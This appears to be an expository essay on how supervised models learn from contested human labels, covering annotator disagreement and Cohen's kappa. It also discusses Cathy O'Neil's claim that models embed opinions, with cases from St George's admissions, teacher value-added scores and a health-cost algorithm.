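# Machine learning on subjective and contested questions, and whose standards the labels carry

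## What a label is, and what makes a question subjective

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples that people have already answered. Suppose the owners of a discussion forum want software that finds toxic comments. They collect 10,000 old comments and pay people to mark each one "toxic" or "not toxic". These people are the annotators, and the answer attached to a comment is its label. Engineers then feed 9,000 of the labelled comments to a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. For each comment, the model outputs a guess, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to move the guess closer to the label. After many rounds, the engineers run the model on the 1,000 comments they held back. If its output matches the label on 920 of them, they report an accuracy of 92 per cent.

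The target is what the model learns to predict, here toxicity. The ground truth is the set of labels that engineers treat as correct, both in training and in scoring. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) defines ground truth as the "assumed correct" labels. Their correctness is only assumed, since nothing in the procedure checks them against anything else. A score of 92 per cent means that the model matches the annotators on 92 per cent of the comments, and the score would be no lower if the annotators held views that most of the forum's members reject. This is a small worry with photographs of cats and dogs but a large one with labels such as "offensive", "qualified", "fair" or "harmful", because people who have the same facts still answer differently. Cathy O'Neil's argument that models contain opinions is persuasive largely because of cases like these.

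Chatbots also learn from people's judgments, but here the labels are comparisons. After a language model has learned to continue text, developers show annotators two answers to the same request and ask which is better. In the older method, they train a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons and use its scores to adjust the chatbot. *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on models that grade other models' answers, explains a simpler method that adjusts the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Some developers also write down principles and have a language model pick the answer that fits them better, so the annotator is a machine applying a text that people wrote. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, count choosing the better of two AI answers as annotation, alongside drawing boxes around people in photographs. That seems right, because someone's judgment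 still determines what the chatbot learns to reproduce, and developers can still test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. People whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed about their annotation projects described tired coworkers, and annotators who judged the mood of a text by spotting keywords. An annotator who does this might mark "great, another delay" as positive because it contains "great". Collecting more labels helps with random slips, because if five people label each comment, the other four can outvote one person's lapse of attention. If all five share a bad habit, they need retraining instead.

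Missing information is a separate problem. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, an insult that the insulted group has taken up for its own use. Whether a comment containing one is hate speech depends on who wrote it. If annotators see only the text, adding more of them just adds more guesses. It helps to give them more data about the item, such as the author and the thread, or to let them answer "cannot tell".

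Vague words also cause disagreement. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, made up a pet rule for an apartment building and noted that people would differ over how big a dog must be to count as "large". Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues (2026), in *Data annotations as pedagogical hints*, had students grade the hair visible in photographs of skin as "none", "some" or "a lot", and reasonable people can disagree about where "some" ends and "a lot" begins. Better instructions resolve most of these disagreements. Defining a large dog as one "taller than its owner's knee", for example, would settle many cases.

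Annotation guidelines can raise agreement by forcing people into answers they may not believe. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, describe a 2002 guideline that told annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Annotators who followed it had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in "the nation's capital", even though the sentence was about her having left to get away from it.

Neither instructions nor more labels can resolve differences of taste. If two chatbot answers are equally accurate, but one is brisk and the other chatty, one annotator may prefer the brisk answer and another the chatty one. No instruction will show which annotator is mistaken. More labels only give a better estimate of how many people prefer each answer, as an opinion poll would.

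Conflicting moral and political standards resemble taste in this respect, but people do not dismiss them as easily. When a comment mocks a religion, one annotator may call it cruel to believers and want it removed, while another thinks beliefs are open to mockery and considers removal censorship. Both have read the same words, know who wrote them and understand the term "toxic". The question is contested because informed people keep disagreeing about it when their standards differ. Values also divide annotators on tasks that sound purely descriptive. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) discusses an argument for a multi-party political system on the grounds that it would bring fresh ideas forward. When asked which human values the argument rests on, one annotator answered universalism and another answered achievement and personal security.

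Harvey and colleagues list the same remedy for subjectivity as for ambiguous instructions, which is to improve the instructions. If the instructions say that mockery of religious belief does not count as toxic, annotators' labels will converge. But whoever wrote the instructions has then decided the disputed question, and the annotators only apply that decision. This matters little for the large dog, since hardly anyone minds where the line falls as long as there is one, but in the case of mocking religion, people are arguing about where the line should fall.

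The share of disagreement due to each cause varies by task. According to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), Sandri and colleagues found in 2023 that subjectivity outweighed sloppiness, ambiguity and missing information as a cause of disagreement about offensive language. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, reviewed and classified their disagreements. They had initially given identical answers on between 34 and 82 per cent of comments, depending on the aspect being labelled. After they corrected errors and counted as agreement the cases where they accepted each other's answers as equally correct, agreement was at least 72 per cent on every aspect, so a raw disagreement rate can badly overstate how much people really disagree. Most of the disagreement that remained was subjective, usually a different reading of the comment.

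Asking the same annotator the same question again some weeks later helps separate lasting disagreements from careless mistakes, because careless answers change and convictions mostly do not. The check does not isolate moral disagreement, since a private but steady idea of "large" will also survive it. Hardly anyone runs this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research, of which 56 reported such a measure. The omission also hurts workers, since some project managers treat all low agreement as error and refuse to pay.

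### Finding a fact, predicting an answer, deciding what to do

The apartment building's pet rule also shows the difference between three tasks that people often confuse. The first is to find out whether a dog weighs more than 25 kilograms, a question of fact that can be answered by weighing it. The second is to predict what share of the residents would say that the dog breaks the rule. This also has a right answer, which could be found by surveying the residents. The third is to decide whether the building ought to keep the dog out.

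A model can be scored on the fact and on the prediction because each has an answer that can be held back and compared with the model's. The decision has no such answer, so anyone who wants to score a model on it must first collect people's verdicts, and the model is then predicting those verdicts. This can be very useful; a building manager might want software that anticipates the residents' views. But a high score shows only that the model has captured what the residents think, not that they are right or that they, rather than the landlord or the dog owners, are the people to ask. *JudgeProfile* (2026), an engineering study of models that grade chatbot answers, likewise concludes that making such a model more perceptive leaves open whose standards it should follow. The study therefore recommends that developers state which qualities the model should put first and how it should settle conflicts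 between them.

Developers also confuse fact-finding with judging when they train a model to detect the features a rule mentions and then treat every detection as a violation. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that this is standard practice, but say companies disclose too little about their labels for anyone to prove it.

### From one true label to human label variation

For most of the field's history researchers assumed that every item has one true label and that annotators are imperfect instruments for reading it. On that assumption disagreement is noise, and the natural measure of a dataset's quality is how often its annotators agree. Raw agreement flatters, however, because two people who both answer "not toxic" nearly every time will coincide often without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. James (2026),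 in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Suppose annotators A and B both label the same 100 comments:

| | B: toxic | B: not toxic | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: toxic | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: not toxic | 5 | 75 | 80 |
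| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 75 = 85 comments, so Pₒ = 0.85. If each assigned labels at random but at their usual rates, they would both say "toxic" on 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 of the comments and both say "not toxic" on 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. That makes Pₑ = 0.03 + 0.68 = 0.71, and κ = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.14 / 0.29, or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

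Now suppose the pool contains more toxic comments, so that A marks 50 of the 100 as toxic and B marks 45, and they again agree on 85. Chance agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.70. On a widely used verbal scale from 1977, agreement is "moderate" in the first case and "substantial" in the second, though A and B agreed equally often in both. James warns about this sensitivity to lopsided labels, and also that annotators can be consistent (reliability) without measuring the right thing (validity). For example, two annotators who mark every comment containing a swear word as toxic, and no others, will reach a kappa of 1.

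In 2015, Aroyo and Welty challenged seven "myths" of annotation, among them that each example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. As evidence, they used experiments that asked crowds of online workers which medical relation a sentence expresses between two marked terms. When a sentence said that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". When a sentence said that antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War and that DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus, the workers split between "treats" and "prevents". The split was informative because the sentence does not clearly express either relation. Standard practice could not have detected this, since more than 90 per cent of examples typically had only one annotator. In their experiments, the pattern of answers stabilised only at around 15 workers per sentence.

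They also claimed that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, but the experiments do not support a claim that broad. People differed in how they interpreted a sentence, and whether antibiotics cure typhus does not depend on their interpretations.

Plank (2022) argued in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that a single label makes sense for "What is the capital of Italy?" but often does not for "Is this comment toxic?". She proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, and kept "error" for things like slips of attention. She avoided "disagreement" because it implies that two views cannot both hold. Researchers usually published only the majority label, and she asked them to publish every annotator's answers. The request has had limited effect. Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025, and they describe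 the assumption of a single true answer as still prevailing.

### Testing for a single underlying answer

Neither view has to be right about every dataset, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a way to find out which one fits. They start from the measurement models of psychology and survey research, in which a recorded answer equals a true value plus error. For the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t*, this becomes

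Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μⱼ is the item's true label, βⱼ is error due to the item's difficulty, ρᵢ is the annotator's lasting tendencies, such as expertise or strictness, and σᵢⱼₜ is passing trouble such as fatigue. The rival account replaces μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ. The added term is a stable difference in what annotator *i* takes the right label to be, so two annotators can give different labels without either making an error.

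To distinguish between the accounts, Chew and colleagues used a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had labelled each pair according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and had explained why. Two months later the same four judged which of everyone's labels and explanations made sense, without knowing whose they were. If each item has one answer and some items are hard, approval should vary mainly from item to item. If the annotators differ over what counts as correct, approval should vary mainly with who gave the label and with the pairing of labeller and judge, because like-minded people approve of each other's answers.

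The annotators approved of about 90 per cent of labels in a typical case. On the model's log-odds scale, the variance in approval was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, 0.23 between pairings and 0.02 between the people who gave the labels. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this dataset better than a single shared truth.

The numbers look more mixed than that. Under their profile for individual truths, the labeller and pairing variances should far exceed the item variance, but here they are much smaller. The largest figure, the one for judges, may reflect only differences in strictness, and a strict examiner and a lenient one can still mark an exam against the same answer key. The sixteen pairings also include each annotator judging their own earlier labels, which could produce part of the pairing effect.

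A second result is consistent with their conclusion. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of error of other items when the researchers measured error against the consensus label, but only 0.68 times the odds when they measured it against each annotator's own later verdict. Annotators who departed from the consensus on these items tended to stand by their labels. This result follows partly from the definition of ambiguity, because an item counted as ambiguous when annotators had accepted more than one label for it.

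Chew and colleagues caution that a pairing effect suggests but does not prove that there are several defensible readings, since two annotators who share a bad shortcut will also approve of each other's work. They advise spending money on clearer items and instructions when disagreement comes mainly from item difficulty, and keeping the individual answers and training on their spread when it comes mainly from lasting differences between annotators. They ran the full test on only one task, deciding what follows from a sentence, because few datasets contain the repeated judgments it needs.

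## Cathy O'Neil's argument that models contain opinions

Cathy O'Neil's argument starts with the opinions that can enter a model before any annotator has labelled an example, because someone must first decide what the model will predict and which records it will learn from. O'Neil is a mathematician who worked at a hedge fund, left finance after the housing crash and became a data scientist. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), she attacks, among other things, the scores that officials use to dismiss teachers or lengthen prison sentences. The Los Angeles Times (2016) quoted the book's best-known sentence, "Models are opinions embedded in mathematics." She argues that the most dangerous models combine large scale, secrecy and the capacity to do harm.

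### The family dinner

In her Cato Unbound essay *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms* (2017), O'Neil defines an algorithm as a system "trained on historical data and optimized to some definition of success". Her example is cooking for her family. The data are the ingredients in her kitchen and the time she has, and a dinner succeeds if her children eat their vegetables. She deliberately leaves some foods, such as ramen noodles and sprinkles, out of the data. Her children would define success differently, and over time their definition would produce very different meals. In a passage of the book quoted on Goodreads' *Weapons of Math Destruction Quotes* page, she excludes Pop-Tarts and says that by doing so she imposed her ideology on the model.

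The labels in this example are factual, since anyone at the table can see whether a child ate the carrots. The opinion lies in the builder's decision that eating carrots counts. A model can therefore contain its builder's opinion even when every annotator would give the same labels. O'Neil adds that builders must also choose how serious each kind of error is, as when staff who screen reports of child abuse weigh needless visits against missed cases. Data alone cannot settle any of these choices. Builders who never think about them still make them when they use whatever data and measure of success are easiest to get.

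### Repeating past decisions at St George's

Opinions also enter a model through its labels when those labels are people's past decisions. O'Neil's example is St George's Hospital Medical School in London. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes the case. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to reduce the work of choosing applicants for interview and to make the choices more consistent. He analysed how the selection staff made their decisions and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview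 purely because of their sex or racial origin.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer who reported the school with his colleague Aggrey Burke, describes the discovery in *A racist episode* (Collier, 2020). In November 1986 he passed an office where an administrator was entering applications and asked him to change one candidate's details. The candidate scored 19 as a white man, which would earn an interview, but 37 as a non-white woman, which would not. The Commission for Racial Equality published the report of its investigation in February 1988. A minister then told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988).

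The program was excellent if judged by how well it matched past decisions. Lowry and Macpherson stress that it introduced no new bias and only reflected the bias already in the system. It did make that bias more uniform, because it processed every surname, while a panel member might overlook one. It also made the bias easy to demonstrate. Collier could measure it in a minute at the keyboard, which he could never have done with a member of the panel.

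O'Neil's account is kinder to the school than Collier's. She wrote that the school noticed the bias and was surprised by it. According to Collier, a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong, and when an administrator raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential. So some of the staff knew about the bias, but the school had no one who both knew and was willing to act.

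In a 2018 Bloomberg column, *Mark Zuckerberg Is Totally Out of His Depth*, O'Neil stated the general point: "Algorithms can't comprehend truth. They just repeat the past." Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had made big promises to Congress about artificial intelligence removing toxic content. O'Neil gave the example of a filter that deletes posts containing a particular word, which determined users can easily evade. "Repeat" is slightly misleading, because the St George's program scored applicants whom the panel had never seen. It applied the panel's past standard to them, which would have been a strength if the standard had been a good one.

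O'Neil was no more hopeful about human moderators. In the same column, she complained that technology executives have no idea how to write a censorship policy and that staff hired cheaply in other countries miss the context of what they read. In a later column, which Newsday carried, she concluded that neither software nor people could do the job.

### A stronger thesis than hers

Readers of O'Neil sometimes infer that models fail whenever the target is a matter of opinion, which goes further than her own argument. She comes closest in a 2014 mathbabe blog post about scoring teachers, *Why Chetty's Value-Added Model studies leave me unconvinced*, where she says nobody should trust a supposedly objective model when "we can't even decide on a definition of success".

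Her best-known sentence applies to every model, so it cannot support the stronger thesis. If a model of vegetable-eating and a model of job applicants both contain opinions, then containing opinions cannot explain why one works and the other fails. Some of her cases also have little to do with opinion. The Australian government's system for recovering overpaid welfare assumed that people earned a steady income all year. Someone who earned 24,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six would be treated as earning 2,000 dollars every month, and so as not entitled to benefits in the months without work. This is a factual mistake that payslips would correct. O'Neil reports that the number of letters to claimants rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a month.

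She also wants people to build better models, which would be pointless if the stronger thesis were true. In the passages on Goodreads, she asks builders to "explicitly embed better values into our algorithms". In the Cato essay, she says she does not know what a "qualified" candidate is, and that a data scientist should turn society's ethical decisions into code without making those decisions alone. In the comments under her 2014 post, she wrote that if a model reliably graded teachers as their principals do, it could replace the principals' scores. A principal's grade is an opinion, so she allowed that a model might predict opinions well enough to be used.

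The stronger thesis also requires that models cannot learn opinions, or that a learned opinion is never good enough to act on. O'Neil's examples don't show that either is true.

### Scoring teachers by their pupils' tests

Her most detailed case is the value-added score, which is meant to measure how much a teacher raises pupils' test results. Comparing raw results would be unfair, since some teachers start with weaker pupils. A typical value-added model therefore predicts each pupil's result from earlier results and background, and credits the teacher with the difference. In its simplest form:

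Aᵢ = λPᵢ + βXᵢ + θⱼ + εᵢ

Aᵢ is pupil *i*'s test result this year, Pᵢ is last year's result, and Xᵢ stands for background facts such as family poverty. The term θⱼ is teacher *j*'s contribution, and εᵢ is everything else, such as a bad night's sleep or a good private tutor. The numbers λ and β come from fitting the equation to all the pupils in a district. Suppose pupils who scored 60 last year and come from similar homes average 64 this year. A pupil of that kind who scores 69 is 5 points above the prediction. The teacher's score is roughly the average of these gaps over a class.

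Success here means a gain in test results. A teacher who gives a class a lasting love of reading gets credit only to the extent that it raises this year's test results. District officials may have good reasons to accept that, but they have made the same sort of choice O'Neil made about vegetables.

Even as a measure of test gains, the score is noisy. O'Neil's mathbabe post *Correlation does not imply equality* (2014) reproduced a graph from another blog that plots pairs of scores for the same teacher, in the same year and subject, from two classes, such as seventh-grade and eighth-grade mathematics. If the score captured a steady quality of the teacher, the two numbers should be close, but their correlation was 24 per cent. She asked readers to imagine a teacher whose true value is 58 out of 100 but who scores zero. Among enough teachers, this will happen to a few, and some of them may lose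 their jobs.

A little algebra shows how bad 24 per cent is. Treat each class's score as the teacher's true contribution plus luck, with the luck independent from class to class. The correlation between the two scores then equals the teacher's share of the total variance:

r = V(teacher) / [V(teacher) + V(luck)] = 0.24

Luck then accounts for 76 per cent of the variance in a single class's score, and the teacher for 24 per cent. On the same assumptions, the correlation between one score and the teacher's true contribution is the square root of 0.24, or about 0.49. O'Neil's thought experiment used 0.24 for that correlation too, which makes the score look worse than her data imply. Averaging over six classes raises the teacher's share of the variance to (6 × 0.24) / (1 + 5 × 0.24), or about 65 per cent. In a 2026 podcast interview, SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years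 On*, she called the score "a random number generator pretty much", but two runs of a random number generator would have a correlation of about zero. In 2014 she took a more careful position, which seems right, that the scores carry some information but are too imprecise for judging individual teachers.

Data from more classes cannot show whether test gains are the right thing to measure, so O'Neil wanted the scores compared with a trusted, in-depth assessment of each teacher. Readers cited studies that found a positive correlation between the scores and principals' ratings. She replied that a positive correlation is too weak a standard when jobs depend on the result, just as it would be for the safety of a carnival ride.

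Even a perfect match between the score and principals' opinions would show only that the score predicts those opinions, and one commenter on O'Neil's blog complained that principals too often count obedient teachers as good ones. If the two measures disagreed, nobody could say which was wrong without first deciding what good teaching is. O'Neil says people disagree about this, and there is no independent ground truth.

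The economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff tried another check, looking at how pupils fared as adults. O'Neil objected that their data began in 1989, before districts attached high stakes to the scores. Teachers who can lose their jobs over a score have a reason to teach to the test, and she pointed to cheating scandals in the Washington area. Her objection gives a reason to doubt that the older findings still hold where the stakes are high, though it does not refute them.

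A researcher at the research organisation Mathematica who had built value-added models for Washington and for Charleston, South Carolina, replied that the book exaggerates. Only about 20 per cent of Washington's teachers received value-added scores. The scores made up 50 per cent of those teachers' evaluations at first and 35 per cent later, and classroom observations and other measures made up the rest. Outside experts did some of the observations, so the researcher argued that officials would have noticed if the scores consistently conflicted with what observers saw. In response to the criticism about secrecy, the researcher pointed out that Mathematica had published five technical reports on the Washington model, covering 2010 to 2014.

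The reply corrects O'Neil on several points of fact but does less to answer her complaint about noise. If every part of the evaluation uses a 100-point scale, an unlucky drop of 40 points in the value-added score lowers a teacher's overall score by 20 points at a weight of 50 per cent, and still by 14 at 35 per cent. Observation is a real check, but someone also has to choose the idea of good teaching that observers use. On secrecy, O'Neil had written in 2014 that a licensing agreement prevented the education department from seeing the source code. She did not name the district, so her account and the reply's may both be true, of different districts.

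### Whether algorithms are morally neutral

Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a think tank, answered O'Neil's essay in the same issue of Cato Unbound. He disputed her claim that there is no such thing as a morally neutral algorithm, asking what moral debate could be involved in matrix multiplication or a program that plays checkers. He argued that algorithms, like hammers, are neutral in the abstract and become a moral matter only when people apply them. He added that the concrete harms in her essay all came from government, and he wanted the strictest rules for government use of algorithms because only governments can lawfully take away people's liberty.

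Watney also warned against "bias fatalism", the belief that bias is inevitable and therefore not worth fighting. Human judges are biased too, and he thought software could offset some of their biases. He cited New Jersey as an example of reform. The state had replaced its bail system with risk-assessment software, and its jail population fell by 20 per cent in six months. The fall could have come simply from a decision to release more people, so it is weak evidence that the software assessed defendants better than the courts had.

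Part of the dispute is about what "algorithm" means. Matrix multiplication has no training data and no definition of success, so it is not an algorithm in O'Neil's sense. A checkers program can be one, but it aims at winning, which both players accept as the point of the game. Watney is right that O'Neil's claim is too sweeping if it means that every algorithm raises a serious moral question, though she allowed that some of the dilemmas are much easier than others.

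His comparison to a hammer doesn't suit a model trained on past decisions. A carpenter decides what to hit, but a second medical school that bought the St George's program would also have got its penalty for foreign surnames. He is more convincing when he says that the use matters. Few people would object to a model that predicts patients' costs for the next year if an insurer used it only to plan a budget, but staff in American hospitals used such a model to pick out the patients who needed the most help.

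### Cost as a proxy for medical need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so health systems buy software to rank patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 paper by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one widely used product with records from a large academic hospital. It compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White.

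The software used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. Cost served as a proxy for need. The software predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Among patients with the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Testing the model only on how well it predicted costs would therefore have revealed little sign of racial bias.

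Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing patients' scores with how ill they were. Patients at the 97th percentile entered the programme automatically, and at that score Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The health system spent on average about 1,800 dollars a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggest several causes, including barriers such as transport and childcare, distrust of medicine, and doctors' own biases. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts spending correctly will rate a Black patient as healthier than an equally sick White patient.

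To estimate the effect, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who entered automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which no model could know in advance, so a better target would not by itself achieve that figure. A second experiment is a better guide to what one could achieve. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target, and looked at the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest:

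| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group. It also made the model's predictions of cost less accurate, which matters only if the goal is to predict cost. Review by doctors did not make up for using cost as the target. They made the final decision on many patients, but 19.2 per cent of those enrolled were Black, against 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

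The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. A 2025 study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, used the same case to test a tool that compares candidate targets on a small sample. With records from 1,024 patients, the tool could identify the least biased of three targets, though people still have to supply the candidates.

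This case supports O'Neil's view that the definition of success deserves more scrutiny than the mathematics. It also weakens Watney's suggestion that the problem is mainly government, since this was a commercial product and cost was the standard target across the industry. But it does not show that models fail on matters of opinion. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that cost was a bad proxy for health because they had diagnoses, blood pressure readings and laboratory results to compare it with, and because few people would defend giving a place to the healthier of two patients. Critics of value-added scores have nothing comparable for good teaching. The health case still involved some choice of target, since there is no single measure of health and the programme existed partly to save money.

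### Secrecy, accountability and choice

O'Neil says in the 2026 interview that years earlier she had approached Optum, a health-services company, about the risk of racial bias in its algorithms, and that its executives declined to pay for her help. By then she was running a firm that audits algorithms, and her account of what makes them dangerous focused less on the mathematics. She told SuperDataScience that an algorithm is terrifying when it is secret, when no one is responsible for checking it or answering for its mistakes, and when people have no choice about using it, rather than because it is complex. The system that frightened her most was the score some judges use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, though some versions are questionnaires whose points someone adds up.

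St George's fits this description well. The program was crude, many of the staff had no idea what was in it, and an applicant could not ask for a different kind of selection. But complexity matters more than she allows, because it affects how much publishing a model helps the people it scores. If a court publishes a points questionnaire, a defendant can see which answer added to the score and dispute it. Publishing the millions of numbers inside a large model would give a rejected applicant nothing so easy to contest.

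Asked whether people hold AI to a higher standard than the humans it replaces, O'Neil answered that both need testing. Before an organisation hands decisions to a model, she said, it should run the model alongside the people who currently make them and compare the results. Afterwards it should keep monitoring several measures, which she calls a cockpit, because a single number is easy to game. Each step requires the organisation to say what it would count as going wrong. By her account, the administrators who adopted value-added scores for teachers never made such a comparison, partly because they could not agree on which existing way of evaluating teachers was best, and adopting the model let them avoid settling that question.

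## Whether a question without an agreed answer can be learned

The administrators who adopted value-added scores without agreeing on what good teaching is were attempting something a sceptic would call impossible. If nobody agrees on the answer to a question, the sceptic says, a model has nothing to learn. O'Neil does not go this far, but some of her readers do. Their argument runs:

1. A model can learn to answer a question only from examples that carry correct answers.
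2. Contested questions have no correct answers.
3. So no model can learn to answer a contested question.

The argument is valid, but training does not require correct answers, and philosophers disagree about whether contested questions lack them. The argument also overlooks the difference, seen in the pet rule, between predicting people's answers and answering correctly. Many of the problems with models of moral judgment come from confusing the two.

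### Training on answers that may not be correct

The first premise fails because training never checks whether a label is right. Suppose 100 annotators read the same comment, and 70 mark it as toxic while 30 do not. If the model gives "toxic" a probability of *p*, the usual measure of error, called cross-entropy, is

L(p) = −70 log p − 30 log(1 − p)

This is smallest where 70/p = 30/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7. The model does best by matching the share of annotators who chose "toxic", whether or not those 70 people were right. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), who are severe critics of moral-judgment models, accept this in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They write that a good model of this kind would at best give the answers you would get by polling the population that supplied its data.

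Training needs some regularity in the labels. If annotators tossed a coin for each comment, a model could learn the odds of the coin but nothing that distinguished one comment from another. People's moral judgments are much more regular than that, though people do disagree. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) studied both the agreement and the disagreement in *SCRUPLES*, using data from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with a standard abbreviation to blame the author, the other person, everyone or no one, or to ask for more information. The researchers collected 626,714 of these judgments on 32,766 anecdotes, with a median of eight per anecdote. In one anecdote, the author said "Sorry, not interested" to a salesman and shut the door, which a friend thought was rude. All seven users who gave a judgment sided with the author.

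Other anecdotes split the forum, so Lourie and colleagues had their models predict the distribution of labels. If a case divides people 60 to 40, even someone who knows the exact split will match a randomly chosen person only 60 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore estimated the score of an ideal predictor, given the overall split of answers but not each person's answer, and used that score as the target for their models.

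Lourie and colleagues also found a way to distinguish disagreement among people from uncertainty in the model. When an ordinary classifier outputs 0.5, half of the people might choose that answer, or everyone might agree but the model can't tell on which answer. The researchers' model instead outputs a positive number for each possible answer. With two answers and outputs α₁ and α₂, the predicted share for the first answer is α₁ / (α₁ + α₂), and the prediction becomes more certain as the sum grows. Outputs of 1 and 1 predict an even split with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Outputs of 50 and 50 predict the same split with a standard deviation of 5 points, so a model can correctly predict, with confidence, that people disagree.

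The models of the time did very poorly on the full anecdotes but considerably better on a companion set of 10,000 pairs of short actions, in which annotators had picked the less ethical of the two. In one pair, the actions were telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the models had more trouble following long stories than learning basic moral judgments. The short pairs may also have been easier because the researchers screened annotators with a tool that scores people's reliability by how well they agree with one another, which may have excluded people with steady but unusual standards.

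### Whether contested questions have correct answers

People disagree even about the heights of buildings, so disagreement alone does not show that a question has no correct answer. Anyone who claims that contested questions have none needs a reason to think they are different, and philosophers have offered several.

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), W. B. Gallie described concepts, such as democracy and art, whose proper use people inevitably dispute. He gave seven conditions. The concept must describe a valued achievement with several parts that people can weigh differently. It must be open to revision as circumstances change, and each side must know that others contest its use of the concept. The rivals must also trace the concept back to an exemplar whose authority they all accept, and their competition must plausibly help sustain or develop what that exemplar achieved. Gallie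 thought these disputes were genuine because each side has respectable arguments, even though no argument will end them.

"Fair" meets most of these conditions. One person calls a hiring model fair because it does not use race, and another because it selects equal shares of each group, and both can appeal to a tradition of equal treatment. "Toxic" fits less well, since people use it to condemn rather than praise and it has no agreed exemplar. If Gallie is right about words like "fair", people will continue to dispute what they mean, while a model trained on one set of labels will keep reproducing the judgments made when the data was labeled.

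Max Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) defines a faultless disagreement as one in which A judges that *p*, B judges that not-*p*, and neither has made a mistake. A short proof seems to rule this out. If *p* is true, B has judged something untrue and so made a mistake, and if *p* is not true, A has. Kölbel avoids this result by making truth relative to a perspective, so that people make a mistake only when they judge something that is untrue from their own perspective. The stable individual differences that Chew and colleagues added to their equation for labels work in the same way.

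The idea that two people can disagree without either being wrong fits annotators who differ over whether chatbot answers should be brisk or chatty. It fits moral disputes less well, because the people in them rarely see the other side as faultless. An annotator who finds a joke about a religion cruel usually thinks that those who would leave it up are mistaken. Whether they are mistaken depends on what, if anything, makes moral claims true.

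Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, the sceptic's second premise is false, and a moral label is a fallible measurement of a fact. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), a paper about the moral-judgment model Delphi, suggests that a realist could treat moral labels like guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, where the average of many guesses can be closer to the truth than a single guess. Talat and colleagues call a similar comparison, with a crowd guessing the weight of an ox, a category error, because morality has nothing like an ox's weight that anyone can check.

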